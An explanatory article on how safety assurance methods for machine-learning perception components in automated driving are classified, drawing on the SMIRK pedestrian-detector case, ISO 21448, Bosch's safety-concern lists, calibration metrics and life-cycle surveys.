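# How safety assurance methods for machine-learning components are classified: by safety concern, target of change and life-cycle stage

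## What safety assurance methods for learned components are, and why they are sorted

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data by machine learning instead of programming it explicitly. A safety assurance method is any technique that makes such a component safer or produces evidence about how safe it is. The term covers techniques as different as collecting training pictures of people in unusual clothes, proving mathematically that small changes to an image cannot alter the output, and adding a runtime monitor, which watches the component in the finished car and reacts to signs of error.

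Much of the work on sorting these methods comes from the car industry, where learned components process camera, radar and lidar data. Most of these components are deep neural networks (DNNs), which are models with many layers and numerical weights set by training.

### A pedestrian detector for an emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one example of a learned component, a DNN that detects pedestrians for an automatic emergency brake. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car. Its code, data and safety documents are public. A radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the software passes the latest camera image to the DNN, which returns a box around any supposed pedestrian and a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold and two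 further checks find nothing odd, the car brakes with full force.

Training starts with images and labels, which here give the position and size of the correct box. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios in the simulator for each of eight human figures and used three of the figures to develop the network. The simulator supplied the labels, whereas people usually draw the boxes by hand for images from real roads.

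The network itself is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, the weights. SMIRK's has about 7.5 million of them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, give the usual choice, the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

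Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An image adds about 0.1 to the loss if that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. Gradient descent computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats this with the next few images. SMIRK's developers ran it on eight images at a time and went through the data ten times.

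No step in this procedure involves a description of a pedestrian. This is useful because, as Willers and colleagues note, nobody can specify the varied appearance of pedestrians well enough for a rule-based program. The drawback is that the network learns whatever correlations between pixels and boxes the data happen to contain.

SMIRK does have written requirements. For instance, the network must detect upright pedestrians whatever their size or appearance, and it must miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues trace most of these to requirements on the data, such as that the images show people at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A reviewer can point to the lines of an ordinary program that implement a requirement, but cannot do the same with the network's 7.5 million weights, so engineers have to judge the network mainly by measuring its output.

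The loss function is also a poor measure of safety. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that standard loss functions weight every example equally. Unless developers add weights for severity, a child ten metres ahead counts as much as an adult eighty metres ahead.

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error that loses the brake signal. A newer standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that are dangerous without any such fault. Engineers call both the standard and its subject SOTIF, after the initials of the title. The danger comes from a functional insufficiency, which is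 a weakness in the specification or performance of the intended function that can lead to a wrong output. Examples in the standard's introduction include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly. The introduction adds that these factors matter particularly where a system uses machine learning.

SMIRK is a clear example. Its network found 99.9% of the pedestrians in the developers' internal test images, but only 78% in the 778 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture, so that part of the body could be out of view. The network missed these pedestrians even though nothing was broken.

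The distinction matters in practice because the two standards can lead to different verdicts on the same function. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver can control it. These ratings give a safety level from A to D or, for the mildest combinations, the label "quality management" (QM), which carries no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly reports that the road is suitable, the feature switches on when it should not. The ISO 26262 analysis labels this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis finds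 that it could cause severe injuries and calls for a further assessment of the remaining risk. The paper then assumes, for the sake of the example, that this risk is too high. The example shows that an ISO 26262 analysis can leave a potentially serious hazard without special safety requirements, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

### From safety concern to hazardous behaviour

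ISO 21448 models how an insufficiency leads to harm. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch add the safety concern as a new first step in that model. A safety concern is an underlying property of a learned component, its data or its evaluation that may make the system less safe.

Suppose a car meets a stop sign of a design that its network has never processed. The safety concern is that the training data contained no similar signs. The functional insufficiency is the network's resulting inability to generalise to them, a weakness that is always present but usually harmless. The new sign is the triggering condition, the circumstance that activates the weakness. The network then fails to recognise the sign, which is the output insufficiency, and the car drives through the junction without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour. An output insufficiency does not always lead to hazardous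 behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also orders drivers to stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

Abrecht and colleagues also describe a network missing a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead the network and that is placed in the scene. The output insufficiency is again the missed sign, but the concern behind it is brittleness, the tendency of DNNs to change their output after slight or contrived changes to the input. Training on manipulated images or adding another type of sensor might help, whereas photographs of more kinds of stop sign would do little. Abrecht and colleagues start from concerns because a team that looks only at the wrong output cannot tell which remedy it needs.

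The patch is also hard to classify as a safety or a security problem. Cybersecurity threats are outside the scope of ISO 21448, and a person who plants a patch is an attacker. Borg and colleagues leave attacks out of their work on SMIRK for that reason, but Abrecht and colleagues use the standard's own model to describe one. A list of safety methods may therefore include or omit defences against patches, depending on where its compilers draw the line between safety and security.

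*PCICF* (2025) cites the standard's pedestrian example, in which detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard because that person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The weakness can also arise earlier, in the specification. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses the case of a pedestrian hidden behind parked cars. The specification did not mention that the road contains hidden areas where people may be standing, and a person in such an area is the triggering condition. The analysis traces the possible collision back to a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

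Terms vary slightly between authors. Willers and colleagues, writing before the 2022 edition of the standard, use "triggering event" for the triggering condition and "error" for the output insufficiency. In the current wording, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) restates it, a triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

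### The safety case and its vocabulary

Safety assurance methods produce evidence for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a talk from the car supplier Continental, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. One claim about SMIRK is that its pedestrian detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence is a test on 92,592 images in which the detector, with its anomaly check switched on, missed 2,927 pedestrians, or 3.2%. The argument linking this test to the claim is that engineers from a different company ran it, using figures (a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker) that appear nowhere in the training data. The full safety case for this one component, in a very simple simulated world,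 rests on 34 documents and other such items.

A claim about the detector's accuracy does not by itself establish a claim about the car's safety. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite two sample claims from an earlier template for safety cases. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that its network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not connect the two figures. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car driving at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The error almost certainly has no effect, yet common metrics count it the same as failing to detect a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Salay and colleagues propose identifying the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in a particular situation, such as a left turn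 across oncoming traffic. Engineers then set separate limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows.

The "given environment" in the definition is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Heavy snow is outside the ODD, so a failure in snow would not count against the safety case, and the developers also kept snow out of the training data. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an open-world ODD down to textures and lighting, so the written ODD can only guide data collection, and the unspecified details have to come from the data itself.

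Verification means checking a component against its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether the requirements and test cases are right and complete. Checking whether the share of missed pedestrians stays within the 7% limit is verification. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, and asking whether they should also cover someone lying on the road would be validation.

Authors use "verification" and "validation" differently, which matters for any classification that has either as a category. In Borg and colleagues' account of the SOTIF process, verification deals with known hazardous scenarios and validation with the search for unknown ones, which is close to the meaning above. Schwalbe's slides give traditional endurance runs as the example of validation. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the portion of the development data on which they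 tune settings, which is not validation in the safety engineer's sense. SMIRK's developers, for example, used 27,843 such images to set the confidence threshold at 0.448.

### What a classification is for

There are many safety assurance methods for learned components. Borg and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Tambon and colleagues that drew on 217 studies about the certification of machine-learning systems alone. Classifying the methods gives the people who work with them a common vocabulary. In *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2024) count this among the main uses of taxonomies.

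One reason to sort methods is to find gaps. If a team lists its safety concerns in a table beside the methods that address them, it can see which concerns have no method. A method that addresses one concern can also worsen another. On the independent test images within 80 metres, SMIRK's anomaly check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The detector still met its requirements, but a team that had filed the check under "unnecessary braking" and looked no further would not have noticed the increase in missed pedestrians.

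Sorting also helps divide up the work. Abrecht and colleagues group their concerns by source partly so that the right teams can address them. For example, data engineers can deal with faulty labels, while the people who train the network work on its brittleness. The same grouping can structure the safety case, with a branch for each concern and the results of the relevant methods as supporting evidence. As Borg and colleagues read them, Willers and colleagues consider it an open question how much evidence a branch needs.

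Schwalbe sorts methods by which safety concern they address, what they change, and when in the life cycle engineers apply them. If SMIRK's developers added training images of partly visible pedestrians, the concern would be unrepresentative data, the target of change would be the data, and the stage would be before training. The anomaly check addresses inputs unlike the training data, works by detection in the surrounding system, and runs while the car is driving.

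*A Method for Taxonomy Development* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives a general procedure for building classifications. A reader can judge much of a classification's quality with three simple tests.

A classification scheme should have a place for every method. A scheme made up only of development phases has no place for a runtime monitor, which operates after development ends.

A safety method can belong in more than one category. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), on security flaws in software, follows a stricter model from biology, in which two animals of the same species always fall into the same groups. Abrecht and colleagues note that sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors, helps against brittleness and against predictions that flicker from frame to frame, and also supports uncertainty estimates. Sorted by concern, it therefore belongs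 in several categories. This overlap does little harm in a table for finding gaps, but it is more awkward when the purpose is to decide which team owns the method.

It takes an experiment to find out whether two people classify the same method the same way. Raw agreement overstates the scheme's reliability, because people who guess will sometimes agree too. If two engineers agree on 70% of the methods where guessing would give 25%, the usual correction yields (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Health researchers have run a test of this kind on a taxonomy of programmes to prevent falls. According to an abstract in *Sample records for taxonomy characterizing complexity*, they compared classifications of ten randomly selected papers and found good to excellent agreement on every item after correcting for chance, but still asked for an independent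 evaluation.

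## Bosch's lists of safety concerns and mitigations, 2020 and 2024

Engineers at Bosch have published two lists organized by safety concern. The first, written by Willers and colleagues in 2020, has nine concerns and ten approaches to mitigating them. Two of its four authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, later revised it with two other Bosch engineers. Their list, published in 2024, has fourteen concerns in four groups and leaves out the mitigations.

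### The nine concerns of 2020

Willers and colleagues define a safety concern as something that either directly causes a functional insufficiency or makes the network so opaque that engineers have trouble judging its safety. They list nine concerns, SC-1 to SC-9, any of which can cause a pedestrian detector to fail.

The training data may be a poor approximation of the real world from the start (SC-1). If every training image comes from a camera at roof height, the detector may miss people when the manufacturer fits the same camera lower on another car model. The world also changes after training (SC-2). Many datasets contain no electric scooters, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to classify scooter riders as pedestrians. Software that assumes pedestrians move at walking speed would then misjudge how soon a rider will reach the car's lane.

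Some dangerous situations are so rare that nobody knows how the network will behave in them (SC-4). A person crawling out from under a lorry, for example, may never occur in any feasible amount of test driving. Engineers can stage such a scene, but Willers and colleagues point out that a network processes pixel values, not the meaning of a scene. How unusual a scene looks to a person may therefore not match how hard it is for the network, so engineers can't reliably pick the critical cases in advance.

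Other concerns come from the network itself. Its behaviour is incomprehensible (SC-3). If the detector misses a woman pushing a pram, nobody can tell from the weights whether the pram, her coat or a shadow was responsible. This makes it hard to apply fault tree analysis, a standard technique for tracing an accident back through its possible causes. The network's confidence scores are also unreliable (SC-5). Networks with the usual loss function tend to be overconfident, and a very common type of network can produce arbitrarily high scores for inputs far from the training data. The detector might give a blurred litter bin a score of 0.97 as a pedestrian, and the car would brake hard in front of a lorry. The network is also brittle (SC-6), so a little sensor noise, a slight rotation or an attacker's printed patch can make the detector miss a pedestrian.

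The last three concerns affect how engineers measure the detector's performance. Test data may overlap with training data (SC-7). Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the detector scores well on people it was trained on but may miss others on the road. Developers also overestimate performance if they keep tuning the detector until its test score is good enough. Labels may be poor (SC-8). If labellers skip people half hidden behind parked cars, the detector learns to ignore such people, and the test won't reveal this if its labels have the same omissions. Common metrics don't account for safety (SC-9). A detector that misses 5% of pedestrians, all far away, has the same miss rate as one that misses 5% directly in front of the car.

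### The ten mitigation approaches

Willers and colleagues number their mitigation approaches MA-1 to MA-10, and three of them deal with data. A well-justified strategy for collecting data (MA-1) starts with a written list of the variations the images should cover: weather, road types, objects, and tolerances in how the factory mounts the camera. Engineers then check whether, and how often, the data contain these variations. Because a list in words can't cover everything that matters at the level of pixels, they also analyse the raw images. One way is to train a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, then sample from the range of those numbers to find kinds of image that the list missed.

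Partitioning guidelines (MA-7) keep all frames of one video in the same set, and may require test images from different days and places. Labelling guidelines (MA-8) specify what labellers should mark and include checks on their work. They can also require extra labels, such as the weather, so that a program can count how often each condition occurs.

Engineers can achieve reliable confidence output (MA-2) in several ways. They can correct the confidence scores after training to match the observed accuracy. They can also use Monte Carlo dropout, running the same image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off each time, and treating disagreement between the runs as uncertainty.

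Grey-box methods (MA-3) give partial insight into the network, for example by highlighting the pixels that contributed most to an output. Willers and colleagues think these methods can make test results easier to interpret, but say someone first has to show that the highlighting is trustworthy.

Defences against attacks (MA-4) begin with a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. Changing pixel values inside a car requires access to its electronics, whereas a sticker on a road sign can affect every car that passes. Willers and colleagues therefore consider physical attacks the more realistic threat. They report that researchers proposed distillation, image compression and several other defences, but others soon broke them. In 2020 they knew of only two defences that had remained effective and gained some acceptance. These were adversarial training, which uses manipulated images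 as training examples, and a slower training method with mathematical guarantees.

Testing (MA-5) covers foreseeable problems and includes random field tests. Deep analysis of the test results (MA-6) looks for systematic weaknesses after each round of development. This analysis should include correct outputs with high uncertainty, because the network may have been right by luck.

Safety-related evaluation (MA-9) covers only the objects that matter to the car's safety and measures errors over time. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may be harmless, since tracking software can fill in the missed detection, but missing the same person in several consecutive frames is serious.

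The last approach is continuous updating (MA-10). Cars send unusual data back to the manufacturer, which trains and validates a new network and installs it in the cars. Willers and colleagues prefer this to letting the network learn inside the car, which has little computing power for validation and hardly any supervision.

### Matching approaches to concerns

This grid redraws the table in which Willers and colleagues summarise which approaches address which concerns. For testing, result analysis and updating, they also name in their text the concerns each approach addresses. Crosses in brackets mark the three entries that appear in the table but not in the text.

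| Concern | MA-1 Data strategy | MA-2 Confidence | MA-3 Grey-box | MA-4 Attack defences | MA-5 Testing | MA-6 Result analysis | MA-7 Data splits | MA-8 Labelling rules | MA-9 Safety metrics | MA-10 Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-1 Unrepresentative data | × | × | | | × | (×) | | × | | |
| SC-2 Shift over time | | × | | | | | | | | × |
| SC-3 Incomprehensibility | | | × | | | | | | | |
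| SC-4 Rare critical situations | × | × | | | × | × | | | | × |
| SC-5 Unreliable confidence | | × | × | | (×) | | | | | |
| SC-6 Brittleness | | × | | × | × | × | | | | (×) |
| SC-7 Overlapping test data | | | | | | | × | | | |
| SC-8 Poor labels | | | | | | | | × | | |
| SC-9 Metrics that ignore safety | | | | | | | | | × | |

The crosses fill 24 of the 90 cells, and 15 of them belong to three concerns: unrepresentative data, rare situations and brittleness. Four concerns have only one approach each. The number of crosses doesn't measure how well a team can deal with a concern. Keeping test data separate is largely a matter of discipline, so one good set of rules may be enough. Incomprehensibility also has one cross, but Willers and colleagues see hardly any chance of fully understanding the black box in the foreseeable future.

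Reliable confidence output has five crosses, the most of any approach. When the score is low, the rest of the system can rely more on other sensors, hand over to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre, but the detector gets no better at handling new or rare inputs. If the scores are wrong, the approach therefore fails for all five concerns at once. That could easily happen, because unreliable confidence is one of the nine concerns. Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution, and such data are the problem in SC-1, SC-2 and SC-4. A safety case that cites confidence scores under five headings has less independent evidence than it appears to.

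The three bracketed crosses are a smaller problem, but they affect anyone who uses the table to look for gaps. In the text, Willers and colleagues write that testing helps with SC-1, SC-4 and SC-6, and the table adds SC-5. For result analysis, they list SC-4 and SC-6, and the table adds SC-1. For updating, they list SC-2 and SC-4, and the table adds SC-6. All three additions are plausible. Engineers need test data to check confidence scores, for example. But a team that wanted to cite one of these entries would find no argument for it in the text.

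Conversely, the cell for the data strategy and shift over time is empty, although the strategy should help with that concern. According to its description, engineers should allow for predictable changes over the product's lifetime, such as ageing sensors.

### Expected calibration error

How can engineers tell whether confidence scores are reliable? Willers and colleagues call this an open question for automated driving, and discuss one common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the network's predictions on a test set into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap, and in its usual form larger bins count for more:

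$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ the total. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap instead of the average.

Suppose a detector draws 300 boxes with only three different scores:

| Confidence | Boxes | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
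| 0.55 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

With five equal bins between 0 and 1, each row falls in its own bin. The ECE is (0.20 + 0.00 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.13, and the maximum calibration error is 0.20. With two bins, all 300 boxes fall between 0.5 and 1. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Yet the scores are useless, because the detector is right three times out of four whatever score it gives. An emergency brake would probably act on every box with a score of 0.95, and a quarter of those boxes are wrong.

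Using very many bins causes the opposite error. If each bin holds a single box, each bin's accuracy can only be 0 or 1. A box with a score of 0.8 then shows a gap of 0.2 if it is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated detector with all its scores near 0.8 would therefore have an ECE of about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Willers and colleagues regard this dependence on the number of bins as a main drawback of both measures. A calibration error computed from boxes also ignores a pedestrian detector's most dangerous mistakes, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses completely has no box and no score.

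Agreeing on the number of bins would not settle how small the error has to be. Willers and colleagues say that, across their whole list, nobody likewise knows when a team has mitigated a concern sufficiently. Many of the approaches have settings with no single correct value, and in many cases engineers can't derive a threshold by analysis. Willers and colleagues hope that work on standards will eventually supply the thresholds.

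### Deriving test cases from a hazard analysis

For foreseeable problems, Willers and colleagues recommend test cases from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes the basic steps. Analysts divide a system into nodes, each representing a function, and list each node's attributes. They then combine the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than", and ask what each combination would mean. In a chemical plant, "no" with "flow" might suggest a blocked pipe.

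Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) to identify which situations a test set should cover. According to AIT (2014), the Austrian research institute where they worked, analysts split the vision system into "locations", define parameters for each, and treat every combination of parameter and guide word as a potential hazard.

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* applies guide words to the parameter "number" of the location "light sources". With "no", there is no light, but electrical noise in the sensor can still produce a false input. With "more", there are two hazards, since too much light can overexpose the whole image or remove shadows that some algorithms depend on. With "less", parts of the scene are too faint. The same procedure would have been useful for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. Combining "part of" with a pedestrian identifies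 the case of people at the edge of the picture, and SMIRK's network missed 22% of them.

Nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced more than 900 entries, according to an article by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. A later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, puts the total at over 1,000.

To check that the hazards are real, Zendel and colleagues marked where they occur in two public datasets and ran six algorithms on the datasets. The algorithms performed clearly worse at the marked hazards than on average. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), they repeated the exercise with five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. They also listed test cases that none of the datasets contained. The results are good evidence that experts can predict what makes images difficult,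 but only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors, because all the algorithms did stereo matching, which estimates distance by comparing two camera images.

A team that uses such a checklist also needs a second test set. To estimate how often a detector fails on the road, the team needs test images that show each situation about as often as it occurs in traffic. Adding many hazards distorts that estimate, and Willers and colleagues warn against mixing the two test sets. The checklist also can't include problems that none of the experts thought of. Willers and colleagues see no alternative to collecting random data in the field and finding those problems by chance.

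Some hazards are too dangerous or rare to film, so engineers generate the images by computer. They then have to show that results on these images carry over to real ones. Willers and colleagues consider this very difficult, because an image can look realistic to a person and still differ from camera images in its pixel statistics.

### The fourteen concerns of 2024

Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns by source. Six of the nine old concerns are the same in substance, though most have new names. The other three are broader, and one of them, unrepresentative data, is now split into four. Abrecht and colleagues also add two new concerns.

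| Source | Concern in 2024 | Concern in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | SC-1 |
| Open world | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | SC-1 |
| Open world | Distributional shift over time | SC-2 |
| Data | Leakage in the development cycle | SC-7 |
| Data | Insufficient labelling quality | SC-8 |
| Data | Susceptibility to biases | SC-1 |
| Data | Domain mismatch | SC-1 |
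| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of model building | New |
| DNN characteristics | Uncertainty quantification | SC-5 |
| DNN characteristics | Brittleness | SC-6 |
| DNN characteristics | Incomprehensibility | SC-3 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Evaluation that ignores safety | SC-9 |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | SC-4 |

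Splitting SC-1 helps to distinguish the possible causes of a failure, such as a detector often missing wheelchair users. Perhaps nobody could describe the many kinds of wheelchair in enough detail to plan the data collection (specifiability). Perhaps the plan was fine, but the recordings contain too few wheelchairs (coverage). The team may have recorded mainly in a district with many steps, where wheelchair users rarely go (bias). Or the data may contain plenty of wheelchairs, but only in computer-generated images that differ from the real camera's (domain mismatch). More recording would help with poor coverage but might not correct a biased choice of district. Coverage and bias are hard to separate, and Abrecht and colleagues accept that their concerns overlap because a mitigation for the overlap helps with both.

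Abrecht and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in the data. They list shift over time and domain mismatch separately, even though both give the detector inputs unlike its training data and the same monitoring software may detect either. They do this to keep engineers aware that a manufacturer can control which cameras and image processing it uses, but can't control fashion or new vehicles.

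The concern about confidence now covers uncertainty more generally. Some uncertainty lies in the data, as when an image is blurred, and a single network can learn to estimate it. Estimating uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the network has learned requires an additional technique such as dropout. Abrecht and colleagues add that a network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, just as any other output can.

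The concern about metrics now extends to the test sets. If most of the pedestrians in a test set are large and fully visible, the average result will be misleadingly good. Speed matters too, because a correct detection that arrives too late can do as much harm as a wrong one.

The first new concern is about the choices developers make while building the network. The 2020 list treated training as a black box. Abrecht and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of data, loss function and network architecture, because each can have side effects that tests don't reveal. For instance, extra training on rare but critical scenes may reduce performance on ordinary ones.

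Misalignment, the other new concern, is a gap between what people want from a system, what they write down and what they build. Nobody programs a learned component's behaviour directly, so two networks can reach the same score but have completely different weaknesses, and a team that compares only their scores won't see the difference.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, the open-world and evaluation groups apply to any perception component for automated driving, whereas the data and DNN groups are specific to deep learning. Their list covers networks that learn perception tasks such as object detection, but not networks that assign one label to a whole image. They note that end-to-end driving systems would raise further challenges.

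### Weighting errors by severity

Abrecht and colleagues connect the concern about metrics to a difference in how two fields understand risk. Safety engineers typically calculate risk as exposure times severity: how often something happens, multiplied by how bad it is. Machine learning minimises an average loss over the training examples. Exposure enters that average automatically, because common situations supply more examples, but severity has to come from the developers. They can add a weight $s_i$ to each example's loss $\ell_i$:

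$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

With standard loss functions, every $s_i$ equals 1. A hypothetical comparison of two detectors shows how much these weights can matter. The test set has 900 distant and 100 nearby pedestrians, and missing a nearby pedestrian counts as 20 times as severe as missing a distant one.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrians missed (severity 1) | 90 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
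| Nearby pedestrians missed (severity 20) | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overall miss rate | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Severity-weighted total | 90 + 20 = 110 | 36 + 200 = 236 |

B misses half as many pedestrians, but its weighted total is more than twice as high. Developers can get the same effect in training by including each nearby pedestrian 20 times instead of changing the loss function. Abrecht and colleagues call this an adjusted exposure.

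The ranking depends on the severity weight. At a weight of 6, both detectors total 96, and below that B ranks higher. A safety case for choosing A therefore needs a reason for treating a nearby miss as more than six times as bad. Abrecht and colleagues cite pedestrian-detection research that derives such weights by analysing which pedestrians are relevant to the car's safety.

### Concerns without mitigations

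Abrecht and colleagues deliberately left out mitigations. They argue that different projects can share concerns, because concerns follow from the application and the type of task. Whether a mitigation works depends on the particular system, and a team has to adapt it for each new use. Abrecht and colleagues also want to avoid mixing problems with solutions. They cite a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety by Hendrycks and colleagues, which places robustness, a property that networks lack, beside monitoring, which engineers do.

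Some evidence suggests that others can reuse the concerns. A publicly funded German project, KI Absicherung ("Safe AI for Automated Driving"), used the 2020 list to structure its safety argument and develop mitigations. Another researcher, Condurache, linked individual concerns to theoretical limits on how well a network can generalise. Abrecht and colleagues also credit the list with influencing ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles then in preparation.

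Abrecht and colleagues mention individual remedies, such as a test set that developers never see, but they provide no table that an engineer choosing methods could check for gaps. A team that wants such a table could start from the 2020 grid. Of its 24 crosses, 19 carry over directly because they belong to concerns that have a single successor. The five crosses for SC-1 need new decisions because that concern has been split into four. Labelling rules, for example, help a team count rare conditions and so check coverage, but they do little about a mismatch between two cameras. The 2020 grid has no crosses for the two new concerns, so the team has to find its own methods for them.

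### A list by stage from Tampere University

In *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022) criticise the 2020 Bosch list and two similar ones as incomplete and partly too vague to put into practice, with no advice on what to do if a team can't reach a goal. Their list has seven concerns, arranged by the stage at which the fault arises. Four belong to training: data that lack some kinds of object, data that don't match real conditions, too few or badly labelled examples, and an unsuitable network architecture. Unsuitable metrics and black-box behaviour belong to evaluation, and defective hardware to operation.

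Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu describe methods and their limits for each concern, and add a backup plan for all but the unsuitable architecture. For hardware, for example, they recommend choosing cameras and processors according to existing safety standards, but point out that rain or poor light can spoil an image even if nothing is broken. Image filters can remove some of the damage, but they can also harm a clean image, for instance by blurring edges. The backup is therefore to let the system reject inputs it is uncertain about.

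Some of the backup plans are less concrete. For black-box behaviour, the suggested plan is to use safety case arguments to "bypass the need for verification/validation for now". This is hard to follow, because much of the evidence a safety case needs comes from verification and validation.

The Bosch engineers leave out broken hardware because they follow ISO 21448, which covers systems that are free of faults. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu include it. They describe their list as complete, but it has no entry for test data that overlap with training data.

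The life-cycle stages in Bosch's lists can also mislead a reader looking for a method. The lists put detectors for unfamiliar inputs under training because the underlying fault is a gap in the training data, but the detectors run while the system is in operation, as SMIRK's anomaly check does.

The number of concerns in such a list depends partly on how the author chooses to divide them. In their slides for the same paper, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu list nine concerns instead of seven, because they separate metrics from benchmarks and add hostile environments. Bakhshi Germi's doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), which reprints the paper, lists eight, because it merges metrics and benchmarks again but keeps the environment separate.

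## The 2019 survey by life-cycle stage and desired property

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, start from what engineers want to achieve, whereas Bosch's lists start from what can go wrong. They divide the life of a learned component into four stages and define the properties, or desiderata, that a good product of each stage should have. Their survey sorts about sixty methods by stage and property. It covers machine learning in general, including uses outside cars such as medical diagnosis.

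### Four stages

In the data management stage, engineers collect data to match the component's requirements. They preprocess the samples, for example by resizing images or adding labels, and augment them with new samples made from existing ones. They also analyse the data to find what is missing. The stage produces two data sets. Developers train and tune the model on one, and an independent team can use the other for verification.

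Borg and colleagues used scripts for most of this work on SMIRK, such as converting the simulator's pixel-level labels into bounding boxes. They also added images without pedestrians, about 2% of the development data, to reduce false detections.

In the model learning stage, developers choose a type of model, set its hyperparameters (settings of the training procedure, such as the number of passes through the data) and train it. They can save time by starting from a model trained for a related task, which is called transfer learning. SMIRK's developers chose an existing network design for its balance of speed and accuracy, but trained it from scratch. The stage produces a trained model and a report on where its performance falls short. If the shortfall is too large, developers return to data management.

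In the model verification stage, engineers encode the requirements as tests and, where they can, as mathematical properties. They test the model on the verification data and try to prove that the properties hold. If the model fails, the results should help engineers decide whether to change the data or the training. If it passes, it goes to deployment with the verification evidence.

In the model deployment stage, engineers connect the model to the sensors and the rest of the system, monitor it in operation and update it. Data recorded on the road can go back into data management for the next version, so the process is a loop even if every test succeeds.

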